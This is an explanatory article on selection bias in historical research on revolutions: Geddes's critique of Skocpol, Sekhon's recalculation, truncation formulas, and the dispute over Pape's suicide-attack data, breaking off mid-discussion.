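# Selecting on the dependent variable in historical studies of revolutions and movements

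## What does it mean to select on the dependent variable?

Selecting on the dependent variable means choosing cases to study by their outcomes. In research on revolutions, it usually means studying the revolutions that happened and leaving out countries that had none. Methodologists in political science and statistics consider this a flaw in research design. A researcher who works this way can learn what the revolutions had in common, but not whether the same features were present in countries without revolutions.

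Selecting on the dependent variable is also the natural way to begin studying revolutions. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), the historian Crane Brinton compared the English revolution of the 1640s with the American, French and Russian revolutions. He set out their "uniformities", including a common life cycle in which moderates replace the old order, radicals replace the moderates, and a reaction against the radicals follows. The book became a classic, and during the Iranian Revolution it inspired advice that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, gave to President Carter. Brinton's four cases are enough to describe how those revolutions went, but judging whether a troubled country is heading for revolution also requires knowing how many countries showed the same early signs and had no revolution.

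### The terms

The dependent variable, or outcome, is what a researcher is trying to explain, such as whether a revolution occurred or how fast an economy grew. A cause, or explanatory variable, is something that helps bring about the outcome. A case is a single unit in which the outcome might or might not occur, such as a country in a given decade or one attempt to seize a state. A case is positive if the outcome occurred and negative if it did not. The population is the full set of cases that a claim covers, whether or not anyone has studied them, and the base rate is the share of that population in which the outcome occurs.

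Which cases count as positive depends on how the researcher defines the outcome. The sociologist Theda Skocpol defined a social revolution as a rapid and basic transformation of a society's state and class structures, carried through in part by revolts from below. In *Revolutions Against the State*, Beck describes this as the most influential definition. It fits the most familiar cases, France in 1789 and Russia in 1917. A coup that only replaces a king with a general would be a negative case under Skocpol's definition but a positive case in a study of how people seize power.

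The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the problem with seven imaginary countries, A to G, of which A and B grew fastest. A researcher who wants to explain their growth has to look for something that A and B have and the other five lack. Visiting only A and B can show what those two share, which is "only half the information needed". If C to G have it as well, it can't explain why A and B grew faster. King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a widely used handbook of research design, made it a rule that researchers must choose cases in a way that allows the outcome to vary. They thought this almost too obvious to state, but complained that the literature was full of attempts to explain the onset of revolutions by studying only revolutions.

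### A thousand bids for power

An example with invented numbers shows exactly what information is lost. Suppose that history contains 1,000 bids for power, meaning attempts by a person or movement to gain control of a state, and that 10 of them succeeded, a base rate of 1%. A historian studies the 10 winners closely and finds that 9 had a gifted orator, which seems to show that oratory wins power.

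Whether it does depends on the 990 losers. Suppose first that 297 of them, or 30%, also had a gifted orator.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All bids | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted orator | 9 | 297 | 306 | 2.9% |
| No gifted orator | 1 | 693 | 694 | 0.14% |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

Here, bids with an orator succeeded about twenty times as often as bids without one. Suppose instead that 891 of the failed bids, or 90%, had an orator.

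| | Succeeded | Failed | All bids | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted orator | 9 | 891 | 900 | 1% |
| No gifted orator | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

In this version an orator made no difference. Nearly everyone who bid for power had one, so nearly every winner did too. The "Succeeded" column is the same in both tables, so biographies of the ten winners, however good, would also be the same, and nobody could tell from them which table was true. Oratory could even have done harm. If 950 of the losers had an orator, bids with one would have succeeded 0.9% of the time and bids without one 2.4% of the time, but 9 of the 10 winners would still have had an orator.

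The full table also has limits. It shows only an association, and a movement with money and followers might attract good speakers but win for other reasons. In the version with 297 orators among the losers, the twentyfold gap also depends heavily on the one winner without an orator. If there had been two such winners and eight with orators, the gap would have been about ninefold. These are ordinary difficulties of inference from evidence, but they arise only once a researcher has more than the "Succeeded" column.

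The mistake comes from confusing two probabilities. The chance that a winner had an orator is 9 in 10 in both tables. The chance that a bid with an orator wins is 2.9% in one and 1% in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one kind of conditional probability into the other, connects them:

P(win | orator) = P(orator | win) × P(win) ÷ P(orator)

With 297 orators among the losers, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.306, or about 0.029. With 891 it gives 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or 0.01. A study of the winners supplies only the first number in each calculation, the share of winners that had an orator. It doesn't supply the base rate of success or the share of all bids that had an orator. The formula also gives a test of association, since bids with a trait do better than average only if the trait is more common among the winners than among all bids. With 297 orators among the losers, bids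 with an orator succeeded about twenty times as often as bids without one, but 97% of them still failed.

Some writers infer that highly persuasive AI would be dangerous from the careers of Lenin, Hitler, Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, and others who talked their way to power. Because these men all won, their careers can help show how common persuasiveness is among winners, but not a persuasive person's chance of winning, which the danger depends on.

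### Leaving out some of the range

Many outcomes come in degrees, unlike the one in the invented example, and a researcher may keep only the cases at the high end of the range, which statisticians call truncation. King and colleagues imagined a business student who wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries. Among all graduates, each extra course is associated with a starting salary about $10,000 higher. The student looks only at graduates who earn at least $100,000, because he wants to be like them, and finds a difference of only about $5,000 per course.

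This happens because graduates who took few accounting courses reach the $100,000 cutoff only if something else, perhaps family connections or luck, has raised their pay. Those without such help drop out of the sample, which narrows the pay gap between the remaining graduates with few courses and those with many. In a similar illustration, *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) showed the slope of the line between a cause and an outcome falling from 0.77 to 0.18 once only the high-scoring cases remained.

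Collier and Mahoney use "selection bias" only for this systematic distortion. They call the winners-only design the "no-variance problem" and object to treating the two as one. The distinction matters because the errors tend to run in opposite directions. Truncation usually makes a real cause look weaker than it is. King and colleagues note an exception, where the cause works more strongly in some cases than in others and the researcher happens to pick those. With winners only, there is no slope to measure, and researchers are tempted to treat any shared characteristic as a cause, as Geddes warned, and so risk giving oratory too much credit.

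Choosing cases by the supposed cause does not have the same effect. If a researcher picked some bids with orators and some without, and only then looked up how they ended, the outcome could still vary. Experiments work this way, as when a doctor gives a drug and then waits to see who recovers.

### Missing by choice and missing by survival

Brinton could have added a country that had no revolution, but sometimes the failures have disappeared from view before any researcher looks for them. The resulting error is called survivorship bias. Cicero tells a story about Diagoras, known as the atheist, whose companions showed him pictures in a temple of people who had survived shipwreck, as evidence that the gods answer prayers. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned. Francis Bacon retold the story in the seventeenth century (translated in the James Lind Library's *Bacon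 F (1645)*). He blamed a permanent weakness of the human mind, which is moved more by affirmative instances than by negative ones, although negative instances are better for testing a general claim.

King and colleagues distinguish bias that the investigator introduces from bias that comes from the world. Their main historical example of the second kind is from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, so a historian who explains the rise of the modern state by comparing England, France and Spain is looking only at units that survived, when most did not. In a simpler example from art history, some European scholars underrated early African art because so much of it was made of wood, which rots, while stone sculpture lasts.

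Studying every surviving case does not solve the problem. King and colleagues give the example of measuring support for New York's Liberal Party by its vote in every district where it endorsed a candidate. The party tended not to endorse anyone where it expected to lose, so this measure exaggerates its support even though it includes every endorsed candidate.

In that example the people under study did the selecting themselves. James Fearon (2002) argued that this can happen whenever a historical "case" results from choices by actors who also influence its outcome. He studied international crises, which states enter only after considering whether the other side will fight. Bids for power probably work the same way. A talented speaker who sees no chance of winning may never make a bid, and so would not appear even among the 990 losers.

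A researcher who chose to leave out the failures can go back and study them. But if the failures left few traces, someone has to find them or estimate how many there were, and the estimate may be poor.

### Where the warning comes from

The search for what successes share has a formal version, which John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement in *A System of Logic* (1843). The investigator collects several instances of an effect and, if they share only one earlier circumstance, takes that circumstance to be the cause. Mill's method of difference instead compares an instance where the effect occurs with one where it does not, when the two otherwise differ in only one circumstance.

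Mill thought the method of agreement weak, because the same effect can have different causes in different cases. If two great artists have only one thing in common in their education and history, that thing may have contributed nothing to their greatness, since each may have become great for a different reason. Mill wrote that when the instances are few, such results have no real value except as suggestions to test by other means. Adding more instances of the same kind helps little, and a single instance that rules out a rival cause is worth more than many that don't.

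Later in the same work, Mill applied this to politics and complained of "the eternal arguments from historical examples", such as Athens, Rome or the French Revolution. He asked the reader to imagine several prosperous nations with nothing in common except restrictions on trade. Even this unlikely case, he argued, would raise a presumption in favour of the restrictions "so trifling as to be equivalent to none at all".

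This is close to the modern warning but not the same. Mill worried that the winners might have won for different reasons, whereas the thousand bids show that the losers may share the winners' trait. He also did not expect negative cases to solve the problem in political history. He argued that two nations cannot be alike in everything but their trade policy, because whatever led them to different policies is another difference between them. He preferred to reason from the laws of human nature and check his conclusions against history.

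Collier and Mahoney trace the modern concern with selection bias to econometrics and the evaluation of social programmes, citing articles by the economist James Heckman from 1976 and 1979 and a 1986 book by the political scientist Christopher Achen. A typical question was whether racially integrated schools raised pupils' achievement. If the parents who chose those schools also differed in other ways that helped their children, a simple comparison would attribute the effect of those differences to the schools.

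Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, applied the argument to the study of war. Several books had used case studies of international crises to argue that rational deterrence theory, according to which credible threats prevent attacks, had failed. But a crisis occurs only once deterrence has begun to break down, and where a threat worked early there was no crisis to study. Choosing crises therefore meant, in effect, selecting failures, which is the same mistake as selecting successes. Achen and Snidal judged the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless", though they also held that case studies are essential for building theories.

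Geddes, citing Achen and Snidal, brought the warning into comparative politics a year later and supported it by re-examining well-known arguments with cases or years that the original studies had left out. She wrote that graduate students all learn that selection on the dependent variable is forbidden, but few remember why. King and colleagues stated the prohibition most bluntly, writing that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also takes other outcomes into account. They advised against such designs. Collier and Mahoney thought this too sweeping, but agreed that a researcher who does without contrasting cases gives up a great deal.

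The warning has had a limited effect on practice. Colin Beck examined case selection in all comparative studies of revolution published from 1970 to 2009. He found many different strategies and only modest awareness of the methodological issues, with little convergence over the four decades.

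## What did Geddes show, and does her test of Skocpol hold up?

Geddes re-examined three well-known arguments and each time reached a different conclusion from the original. She blamed the conventions of the field rather than the scholars, whose work she called "intelligent, plausible, insightful, and possibly true". Her criticism of those conventions has held up better than her own tests. Her best-known test, of Skocpol's theory of revolution, counts against one version of the theory and slightly favours another. It may also rely on countries that the theory never covered.

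### Labour repression and economic growth

In the 1970s and 1980s many scholars wanted to know why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. Governments in all five had kept unions weak or under official control while their economies grew fastest, and a number of writers concluded that this had helped growth. Some thought that foreign investors wanted a controlled workforce, and others thought that export industries needed cheap and disciplined labour. Geddes objected that other countries might have repressed labour just as much and stayed poor.

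To find out, she took Taiwan and all the developing countries for which the World Bank collected data. She left out Communist states, rich oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million people and countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. Growth was easy to measure, as income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression was harder, so she devised a four-point scale and scored each country from the US State Department's human rights reports:

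| Score | What it meant | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes, labour active in politics | India, Jamaica |
| 2 | Free unions, but rules or violence limited strikes, or strikes were rare | Colombia, Malaysia |
| 3 | Unions tied to the government or ruling party, strikes heavily regulated | South Korea, Brazil |
| 4 | Unions illegal or wholly controlled, strikes almost absent, or very severe violence | Syria, Chile after 1973 |

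The five fast growers all had moderately high repression scores, which is why repression looked like a cause. But their scores differed too little to provide evidence either way. Geddes remarked that a careless statistician looking at the same five countries would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that repression had no effect.

She then widened the comparison in stages. r², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line relationship with repression accounts for. Among seven East Asian countries it was 0.56, a strong link. Across the wider developing world it fell to 0.07, and more repression went with slightly less growth. Some theorists had meant their argument only for countries that were already partly industrialised. For countries at least as advanced as South Korea, Geddes reported an r² of 0.01 in the working-paper version of the article.

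The East Asian result is the most instructive, because a specialist on the region could have produced it without choosing any country for its growth rate. Growth in income per head averaged 5.2% a year in East Asia, against 2.2% in Latin America, 1.4% in South Asia and 1.0% in Africa, so anyone who chose the region was selecting fast-growing countries. Historians can likewise select on the outcome without intending to if they study only the countries, decades or parties that are famous for revolution.

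Collier and Mahoney doubted that selection bias explained the contrast. Leaving out cases with low outcomes normally flattens a real slope, as it did for the graduates' salaries, but here the link was far stronger among the fast growers than in the wider group. They suspected that the contrast came from how the other countries were chosen and coded. Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines seemed to be missing from the comparison of advanced countries, although part of the theory concerned exporters at any level of development. Without those three, the East Asian link would have depended on a single country.

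Collier and Mahoney also questioned Chile and Argentina, which combined high repression with low growth. In their view, powerful labour movements had contributed to economic crises there, and both the crackdown and the stagnation followed. The scoring rule made this kind of problem likely. If a regime had held power for at least five years by 1982, its level of repression became the country's score, so Chile's score describes the military government that took over in 1973, while its growth figure starts in 1960. Collier and Mahoney expected a substantial positive correlation once the missing countries were added and the doubtful ones recoded.

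So whether labour repression affects growth remained an open question, and Geddes wrote that a test with only two variables could not disprove such an effect. She found only that slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones, which a study of fast-growing countries alone could not have shown.

### Inflation in Chile

A researcher can also select on the outcome by choosing when the data end. In *Journeys Toward Progress*, first published in 1963, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation might serve as a substitute for political violence. Rival groups could fight for and win higher incomes, but rising prices would soon cancel these "sham victories", and after a few rounds the groups would see that the struggle was futile. He used Chile as his case, with figures that ended in 1961. Inflation there had reached 84% in 1955 and was still 33% in 1959, but it was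 only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, so the Chileans seemed to have learned that the struggle was futile.

Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that inflation rose again. She attributed the two calm years to the policies of Jorge Alessandri, a conservative who won the presidency in 1958 with 31% of the vote. Hirschman might have felt he had no choice about the end date, since those were the latest figures available. But a researcher who sets out to explain a striking final value has still chosen the case by its outcome.

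This is the weakest of the three examples. Collier and Mahoney checked the passage Geddes quoted from Hirschman and found that she had cut a sentence allowing for the opposite reading, that the groups might learn nothing and "nothing is resolved". They also pointed out that stopping in an unusual year makes error likely, but not in any particular direction, so the error is not bias in the statistical sense.

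### Skocpol's theory of revolution

Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) was harder to criticize for selecting on the dependent variable, because she included countries without revolutions. She asks why social revolutions, which she defines as including revolts from below, took place in France, Russia and China.

Skocpol had already set out much of the argument three years earlier in *France, Russia, China*. She began with what she called agrarian bureaucracies, farming societies in which a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class jointly controlled the peasants. The state relied on landlords to help run the countryside, and the landlords relied on the state's soldiers to collect their rents. Peasants in such societies always had grievances, so grievances could not explain why only some of these societies had revolutions.

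In Skocpol's explanation, military competition with more modern countries forces a government to find more money and to reform, which threatens the landlords' privileges. If the landlords have an independent economic base and a share of political power, they can obstruct the reforms. The elite then splits, and the old administration and army fall apart. If the villages are also cohesive and free of day-to-day supervision by landlords, the peasants can use the collapse to rebel, and the result is a social revolution. Skocpol argued that organised revolutionary leaders could have much effect on events only after such a breakdown.

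In Russia, by contrast, landlords were too weak to block reform, so the elite held together after defeat in the Crimean War of the 1850s. The state collapsed only under the far greater strain of the First World War.

Skocpol checked two steps of this explanation against countries that had no social revolution. Prussia around 1800 and Japan in the late nineteenth century faced military threats at least as serious as France's, but their landed classes could not obstruct reform and their elites stayed united. In England between 1640 and 1660 and in Germany in 1848, the elite did split, but villages had little autonomy and no peasant revolution followed. Brinton counted England in the 1640s among his four revolutions, but it is a negative case under Skocpol's narrower definition. A social revolution was conceivable in all of these places, which James Mahoney and Gary Goertz would later require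 of negative cases under their possibility principle.

Geddes called Skocpol's design more sophisticated than the studies of economic growth and her use of contrasting cases "a step in the right direction", though she would have preferred more cases, chosen without regard to their outcomes. Her main complaint was that Skocpol offered no contrasting cases for the first step in her causal argument, the claim that defeats in war, threats of invasion and colonial struggles "directly contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises".

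Prussia and Japan could not test the first link because both were under threat, as France was. Comparing them with France reveals something about landlords but little about threats. A test needs countries whose landlords and villages fit the theory, some of them threatened and some not. Without such countries, we know that foreign threat was present in the successes but not how common it was elsewhere, as with oratory in the ten winning bids for power. Geddes suspected that foreign threat was very common. France in the late eighteenth century was arguably the most powerful country in the world and less threatened than its neighbours, so if France counted as threatened, very many countries without revolutions would too.

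### The Latin American test

Geddes wrote that a researcher would ideally find every country since the French Revolution with the right class and village structure and see whether revolutions were more frequent in the threatened ones. Since that was practically impossible, she settled on nine countries in Spanish America that fitted the description: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay.

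In all nine countries, the dominant classes drew independent wealth from land or mines and shared political power well into the twentieth century. Many exploited peasants lived in self-governing villages, often with a long history of disputes with big landowners over land and water. Geddes admitted that others might question how free these peasants were from the landlords. She cited the revolutions and long peasant insurgencies that had occurred in most of these countries as evidence that they were free enough.

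Geddes replaced the vague idea of a threat with defeat in a war accompanied by invasion or loss of territory, which is easier to identify. She then checked whether a social revolution followed within 20 years of each defeat.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated, and invaded or lost territory | Bolivia (revolution in 1952, after defeat in 1935) | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
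| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All others |

Seven serious defeats were not followed by a revolution, one was, and two revolutions came without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that Skocpol's findings would have been different if she had looked at a broader range of cases.

The two revolutions without defeat are weaker evidence against Skocpol than the seven defeats without revolution. Geddes deliberately required a more severe threat than France had faced, and she accepted that Mexico and Nicaragua might have faced lesser pressures that Skocpol would count as threats. The defeats are harder to dismiss, because a country that had lost a war and territory was surely threatened. Geddes also argued that lowering the threshold enough to include Mexico and Nicaragua would add dozens of years in which a country was threatened but no revolution followed.

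Geddes's list of revolutions is defensible but open to dispute. She treated Cuba in 1959 as an intermediate case because the lower classes had not risen on a massive scale. Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* counts it as a major social revolution, along with Mexico, Bolivia and Nicaragua. Geddes also noted that long insurgencies in El Salvador, Peru and Guatemala might still end in revolution, so her series, like Hirschman's, had an uncertain end date.

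### Sekhon's recalculation

In 2004 the political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon pointed out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that Geddes had never compared the chance of revolution after a defeat with the chance of revolution without one. In her table, one defeat in eight led to revolution. The chance without a defeat depends on how many peaceful, revolution-free periods belong in the empty box marked "All others."

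Sekhon filled it in two ways. Geddes had allowed 20 years for a defeat to take effect, so he treated every 20 years with neither a defeat nor a revolution as one observation. To be conservative, he began with only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table: Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. They had 684 such years, or 34.2 observations. Adding the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua gives

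2 ÷ (34.2 + 2) ≈ 1 in 18.

Counting all nine countries from independence to 1989 gives 1,337 years, or 66.85 observations, and

2 ÷ (66.85 + 2) ≈ 1 in 34.

On these figures, seven out of eight defeats were not followed by a revolution, but neither were there revolutions in 94% to 97% of the periods without a recent defeat. A revolution was therefore between two and four times as likely after a defeat as without one. The same was true of the thousand bids, where bids with an orator could win far more often than other bids and still mostly lose.

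Whether the table counts against Skocpol therefore depends on what she was claiming. If she meant that foreign threat is sufficient, always bringing revolution once the class and village structures are in place, the seven defeats without a revolution refute her. Sekhon thought the table also ruled out threat as a necessary condition, one without which revolution never occurs, but Geddes's high threshold for threat doesn't allow that conclusion. He also acknowledged that the political scientist Douglas Dion would classify Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 as cases with neither a defeat nor a revolution, in which case threat could still be necessary. If Skocpol claimed only that threats make revolution more likely, the table gives her some support.

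Skocpol's writing supports the stricter reading. In 1984 she wrote that comparative history looks for combinations of causes that "necessarily (rather than probably)" account for an outcome, so Geddes had good reason to test a claim of that kind. Mahoney, whom Sekhon cites, replied that Skocpol also compared degrees of threat, for example when she held that foreign pressure mattered much more in Russia than in France. He argued that such comparisons fit a probabilistic theory better.

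None of this fixed Skocpol's original research design. Sekhon wrote that he did not dispute the criticism of it, and that she had failed to supply the data for comparing the two probabilities. He could calculate them only because Geddes had collected defeats that did not lead to revolution, since a study of France, Russia and China could not have supplied either figure.

His result is also fragile. It depends on three revolutions, and only one of them, Bolivia's, followed a defeat, 17 years later. If Geddes had allowed 15 years instead of 20, Bolivia's revolution would have moved to the lower row, leaving no revolutions after eight defeats. Counting Cuba as a third revolution without a defeat would raise the comparison rate from 1 in 18 to about 1 in 12, or from 1 in 34 to about 1 in 23, before adding any of Cuba's peaceful years. Revolution would still be more common after defeat, but by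 a smaller margin.

Using the larger count of about 77 observations and assuming that each is independent, Sekhon found a 94% probability that revolution was more likely after a defeat than without one. A cruder check gives weaker support. If three revolutions fell at random among those observations, at least one would land among the eight defeats about 28% of the time, or about 46% of the time with the smaller count of about 44. Independence is also doubtful, because Peru and Bolivia were allies when they lost the wars that ended in 1839 and 1883, and Bolivia accounts for half of the eight defeats.

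More cases would reduce the role of chance but would not remove confounding, which occurs when another factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Sekhon gives the example of a weak state, which may be more likely both to attract foreign attack and to have a revolution. Defeated countries would then have more revolutions even if defeat had no effect. A historian of Bolivia wants to know whether the revolution of 1952 would have happened without the defeat of 1935. Comparing how often defeated and undefeated countries had revolutions cannot answer that unless the two groups were otherwise alike.

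### Did the theory apply to Latin America?

Collier and Mahoney raised the more basic objection that Geddes had tested Skocpol's argument on countries it was not meant to cover. In the introduction and conclusion of her book, Skocpol denied that she was offering a general theory of revolution. She limited her argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been under colonial rule. Elsewhere, she expected the causes to differ because of colonial legacies, economic dependence and modern armies that stood apart from the landed class. A different pattern in Latin America would therefore be consistent with her argument. None of Geddes's nine countries met Skocpol's conditions, and Skocpol had explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952, two of the three revolutions in the table.

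The earlier article supports them up to a point. In it, Skocpol named eight clear cases of agrarian bureaucracy (China, Russia, France, Prussia, Austria, Spain, Japan and Turkey), none of them in Latin America. She described governments that could still respond independently to foreign pressure because they were not yet dependent on richer powers. So she did not invent the restriction to escape Geddes's criticism, which came 14 years later.

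But Skocpol also made claims about countries beyond the list. In the same article she wrote that her hypotheses could achieve "a potentially general significance", and that the absence of the conditions she had found in France, Russia and China explained why social revolutions had failed or never occurred in other societies. According to *The Mexican Revolution*, an account of how scholars have interpreted that revolution, she suggested in passing that her analysis might cover Mexico, which is hard to reconcile with Collier and Mahoney's reading. In later passages reproduced in *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014), she described the Iranian revolution as a challenge to the expectations about causes that she had formed from her three cases, which implies that she thought those cases had implications for other countries.

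A scope condition also needs a reason. Sekhon sided with Geddes and could not see why the causal theory should apply only within the limits Skocpol set. If landlords could block reform and villages could rebel, why should it matter that Spain had once ruled the country? A good answer would identify a step in the causal chain that works differently in a former colony.

The sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley offers a plausible reason for the restriction, though it would have to be checked country by country. Latin American states often relied on taxes on foreign trade and on many small consumption taxes, while direct taxes stayed weak. In Skocpol's theory, a threatened government comes into conflict with landlords because it needs their money or has to reform their privileges. A government that could raise revenue by taxing trade might avoid that conflict, so defeat would be less likely to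 split the elite.

Geddes should have said more on this point, by the standard of her own later work. She revised the article as a chapter of *Paradigms and Sand Castles* (2003), a handbook on research design. Panzano, in *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, reports that in the book Geddes tells researchers to define the full set of potential observations and to choose cases that represent the domain of the theory under test. In the 1990 article she argued carefully that the nine countries had the right landlords and villages, but she did not mention Skocpol's limits or explain why they should not apply. She had conceded in the working paper that some characteristic of this group of countries might invalidate the test, but the published version omits this caveat.

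The scope objection is therefore a good defence of Skocpol's account of France, Russia and China. But if Latin America is outside the theory, the table can't support the theory either, and Sekhon's two-to-four-fold difference applies only to Latin America. The objection also narrows the theory. *No Other Way Out* notes that more social revolutions took place during the Cold War than in all of history before the Second World War, and few of those Cold War countries were agrarian bureaucracies that had escaped colonial rule. George Lawson's *Happy anniversary?*, a review written forty years after Skocpol's book appeared, still ranked the book as the pre-eminent study of revolutions, but judged that the research it inspired had run its course, partly because that research could not deal with the different settings in which revolutions now arise.

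The objection also does not answer Geddes's original complaint. Even among agrarian bureaucracies, Skocpol did not show that revolutionary crises were rarer where foreign pressure was weaker. Austria, Spain and Turkey could provide a test, since they are on her own list of places where the theory was supposed to hold but play no part in the comparisons that Geddes summarised. The work would be slow, because someone would have to establish what each country's landlords and villages were like and how severe the threats to it were in different periods.

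### What Geddes left for studies of successes

Geddes still saw value in studying revolutions that succeeded. She thought such studies "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about", and useful for suggesting possible causes and finding cases that existing theories could not explain. In her 2003 book, as Panzano summarises it, she again allows that they can help in investigating causal mechanisms. She also advises historians there to break a single case into several observations when they cannot get evidence on many countries.

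Skocpol's work contains examples of each. She got the idea that foreign competition can set a government against its own landlords from studying a few revolutions closely, and she would never have got it from a table of defeats. A single positive case, Iran, was enough to make her reconsider her views about causes. Geddes did not accept that the revolutions that had suggested a theory could also serve, by themselves, as the test of it.

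## What can be learned from successes alone?

Geddes's view of successes is right for most theories of revolution, which hold that some condition makes revolution more likely. But a single success can prove that an outcome is possible, and a few successes can refute the claim that something is necessary for it. Close study of a success can also help establish what caused it. Successes alone can't establish the size of a cause's effect, and estimates based on them are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

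### How much selection hides

When an outcome varies by degree, we can calculate how much selecting on it flattens the slope relating the cause to the outcome. Crawford (1975), in *Estimating Earnings Functions from Truncated Samples*, used an example with nine cases, small enough to check by hand. The cause takes the values −1, 0 and 1, with three cases at each value. The three outcomes at each value are one less than the cause, equal to it and one more than it. Each one-unit increase in the cause therefore raises the average outcome by one.

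Crawford then removed the three cases with outcomes above zero. All three cases with a cause of −1 remain, and their outcomes average −1. Two cases with a cause of 0 remain, averaging −0.5, and one case with a cause of 1 remains, with an outcome of 0. Each step up in the cause now seems to raise the outcome by only a half. Crawford removed the high outcomes because he was interested in surveys of poor families, but removing the low ones shrinks the apparent effect in the same way.

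There is an exact formula for a cause and an outcome that are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how they go together. If a researcher keeps only the cases above some cutoff on the outcome, the slope among those cases is the true slope multiplied by

θ ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − θ)).

Here ρ is the correlation between cause and outcome in the whole population, and θ is the share of the outcome's variance (a measure of its spread) that remains after the cut.

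The formula follows from the definition of a slope as the covariance of cause and outcome (how far they move together) divided by the variance of the cause. Selecting cases by outcome removes whole levels of the outcome but doesn't change the mix of cases at the levels that remain, so the covariance shrinks in proportion to the outcome's variance, to θ times its old value. The variance of the cause shrinks less. A share ρ² of it varies with the outcome and falls to θ times its old value, while the remaining 1 − ρ² is unrelated to the outcome and stays the same. The variance of the cause is therefore ρ²θ + 1 − ρ², or 1 − ρ²(1 − θ), times its old value. Because the covariance shrinks by more than this, the slope is flatter.

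Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the researcher keeps only the top tenth of cases. θ is then about 0.17, according to the formula for the variance of a truncated bell curve in William Greene's textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables*. The slope falls to 0.17 ÷ (1 − 0.25 × 0.83), or about 21% of its true value. The table gives the same calculation for other cutoffs and for a much stronger cause.

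| Cases kept | Variance remaining (θ) | Slope as a share of the true slope, ρ = 0.5 | Slope as a share of the true slope, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.36 | 43% | 75% |
| Top tenth | 0.17 | 21% | 52% |
| Top hundredth | 0.10 | 13% | 36% |

Even mild selection can considerably shrink the estimated slope. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (Elwert and Segarra 2020) uses the same variance factor for a related problem, and its figures imply that dropping the lowest 29% of cases halves the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that would reduce the slope to 57% of its true value.

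The formula applies to only one cause. Crawford found that when there are several, the estimated effect of any one of them could be biased in either direction. Greene reports that in practice the estimates are usually too close to zero.

A researcher who knows enough about the cutoff can sometimes undo the distortion. Greene cites a 1987 newspaper report that American households with incomes of at least $100,000 made $142,000 on average, and that only 2% of households were in this group. Assuming that incomes follow a standard lopsided curve, he estimated from this that the average for all households was $25,554. The official figure was about $25,000. The method worked only because the report included the base rate of 2% and the shape of the curve was roughly known, and historians of revolution rarely have either piece of information.

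People who read about winners tend to make the opposite error. Suppose politicians' speaking ability had a correlation of 0.5 with the power they gained. Among the most successful tenth, the better speakers would have gained only slightly more power than the worse ones, and a statistician might conclude that speaking hardly mattered. A reader of their biographies would notice that most of them spoke well and might conclude that speaking was the main reason they succeeded. Someone studying only Geddes's five fast-growing countries could make the same two mistakes about labour repression.

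The winners' other advantages can also mislead researchers. On the same assumptions, politicians in the top tenth would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average as speakers, and about 1.5 above in the combined effect of everything else, such as money, timing and luck. A biographer who looks closely at any one of them will find an unusual mix of circumstances. Collier and Mahoney call the resulting mistake "complexification based on extreme cases". The researcher finds, often correctly, that a special combination of causes led to an extreme outcome, and then assumes that it explains ordinary cases too.

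Collier and Mahoney's example is Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), which covered ten trading nations, all of them highly competitive or quickly becoming so. Porter did compare successful industries with unsuccessful ones inside those countries. But any factor that lifts a whole economy would have been present in most or all of the ten, so comparing the countries would hardly have revealed it. Porter concluded that each nation's problems were unique, and Collier and Mahoney suspected that his choice of countries had inclined him toward that conclusion.

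### Pape's study of suicide attacks

Research on terrorism produced a fierce dispute over positive cases. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) tried to list every suicide attack in the world from 1980 to 2001. He counted 188, and they were becoming more frequent, with 31 in the whole of the 1980s and 53 in 2000 and 2001 alone. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, whose ideology was partly Marxist, carried out 75, more than any other group. Pape cited them against the many writers who blamed religious fanaticism. He argued that the strategic purpose of suicide campaigns was to make democracies withdraw their forces from land the attackers considered their own.

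All but ten of the attacks fit this description. Pape inferred from them that foreign occupation and suicide terrorism were closely associated, and he warned that occupying more countries might well produce more terrorists.

Pape found that 178 of 188 suicide attacks (94.7%) were responses to occupation. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) replied in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that his data could not reveal any association between occupation and suicide attacks. His conclusion required comparing the share of occupation-related attacks that were suicide attacks with the same share among other attacks. The difference between those shares, called the attributable risk, can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

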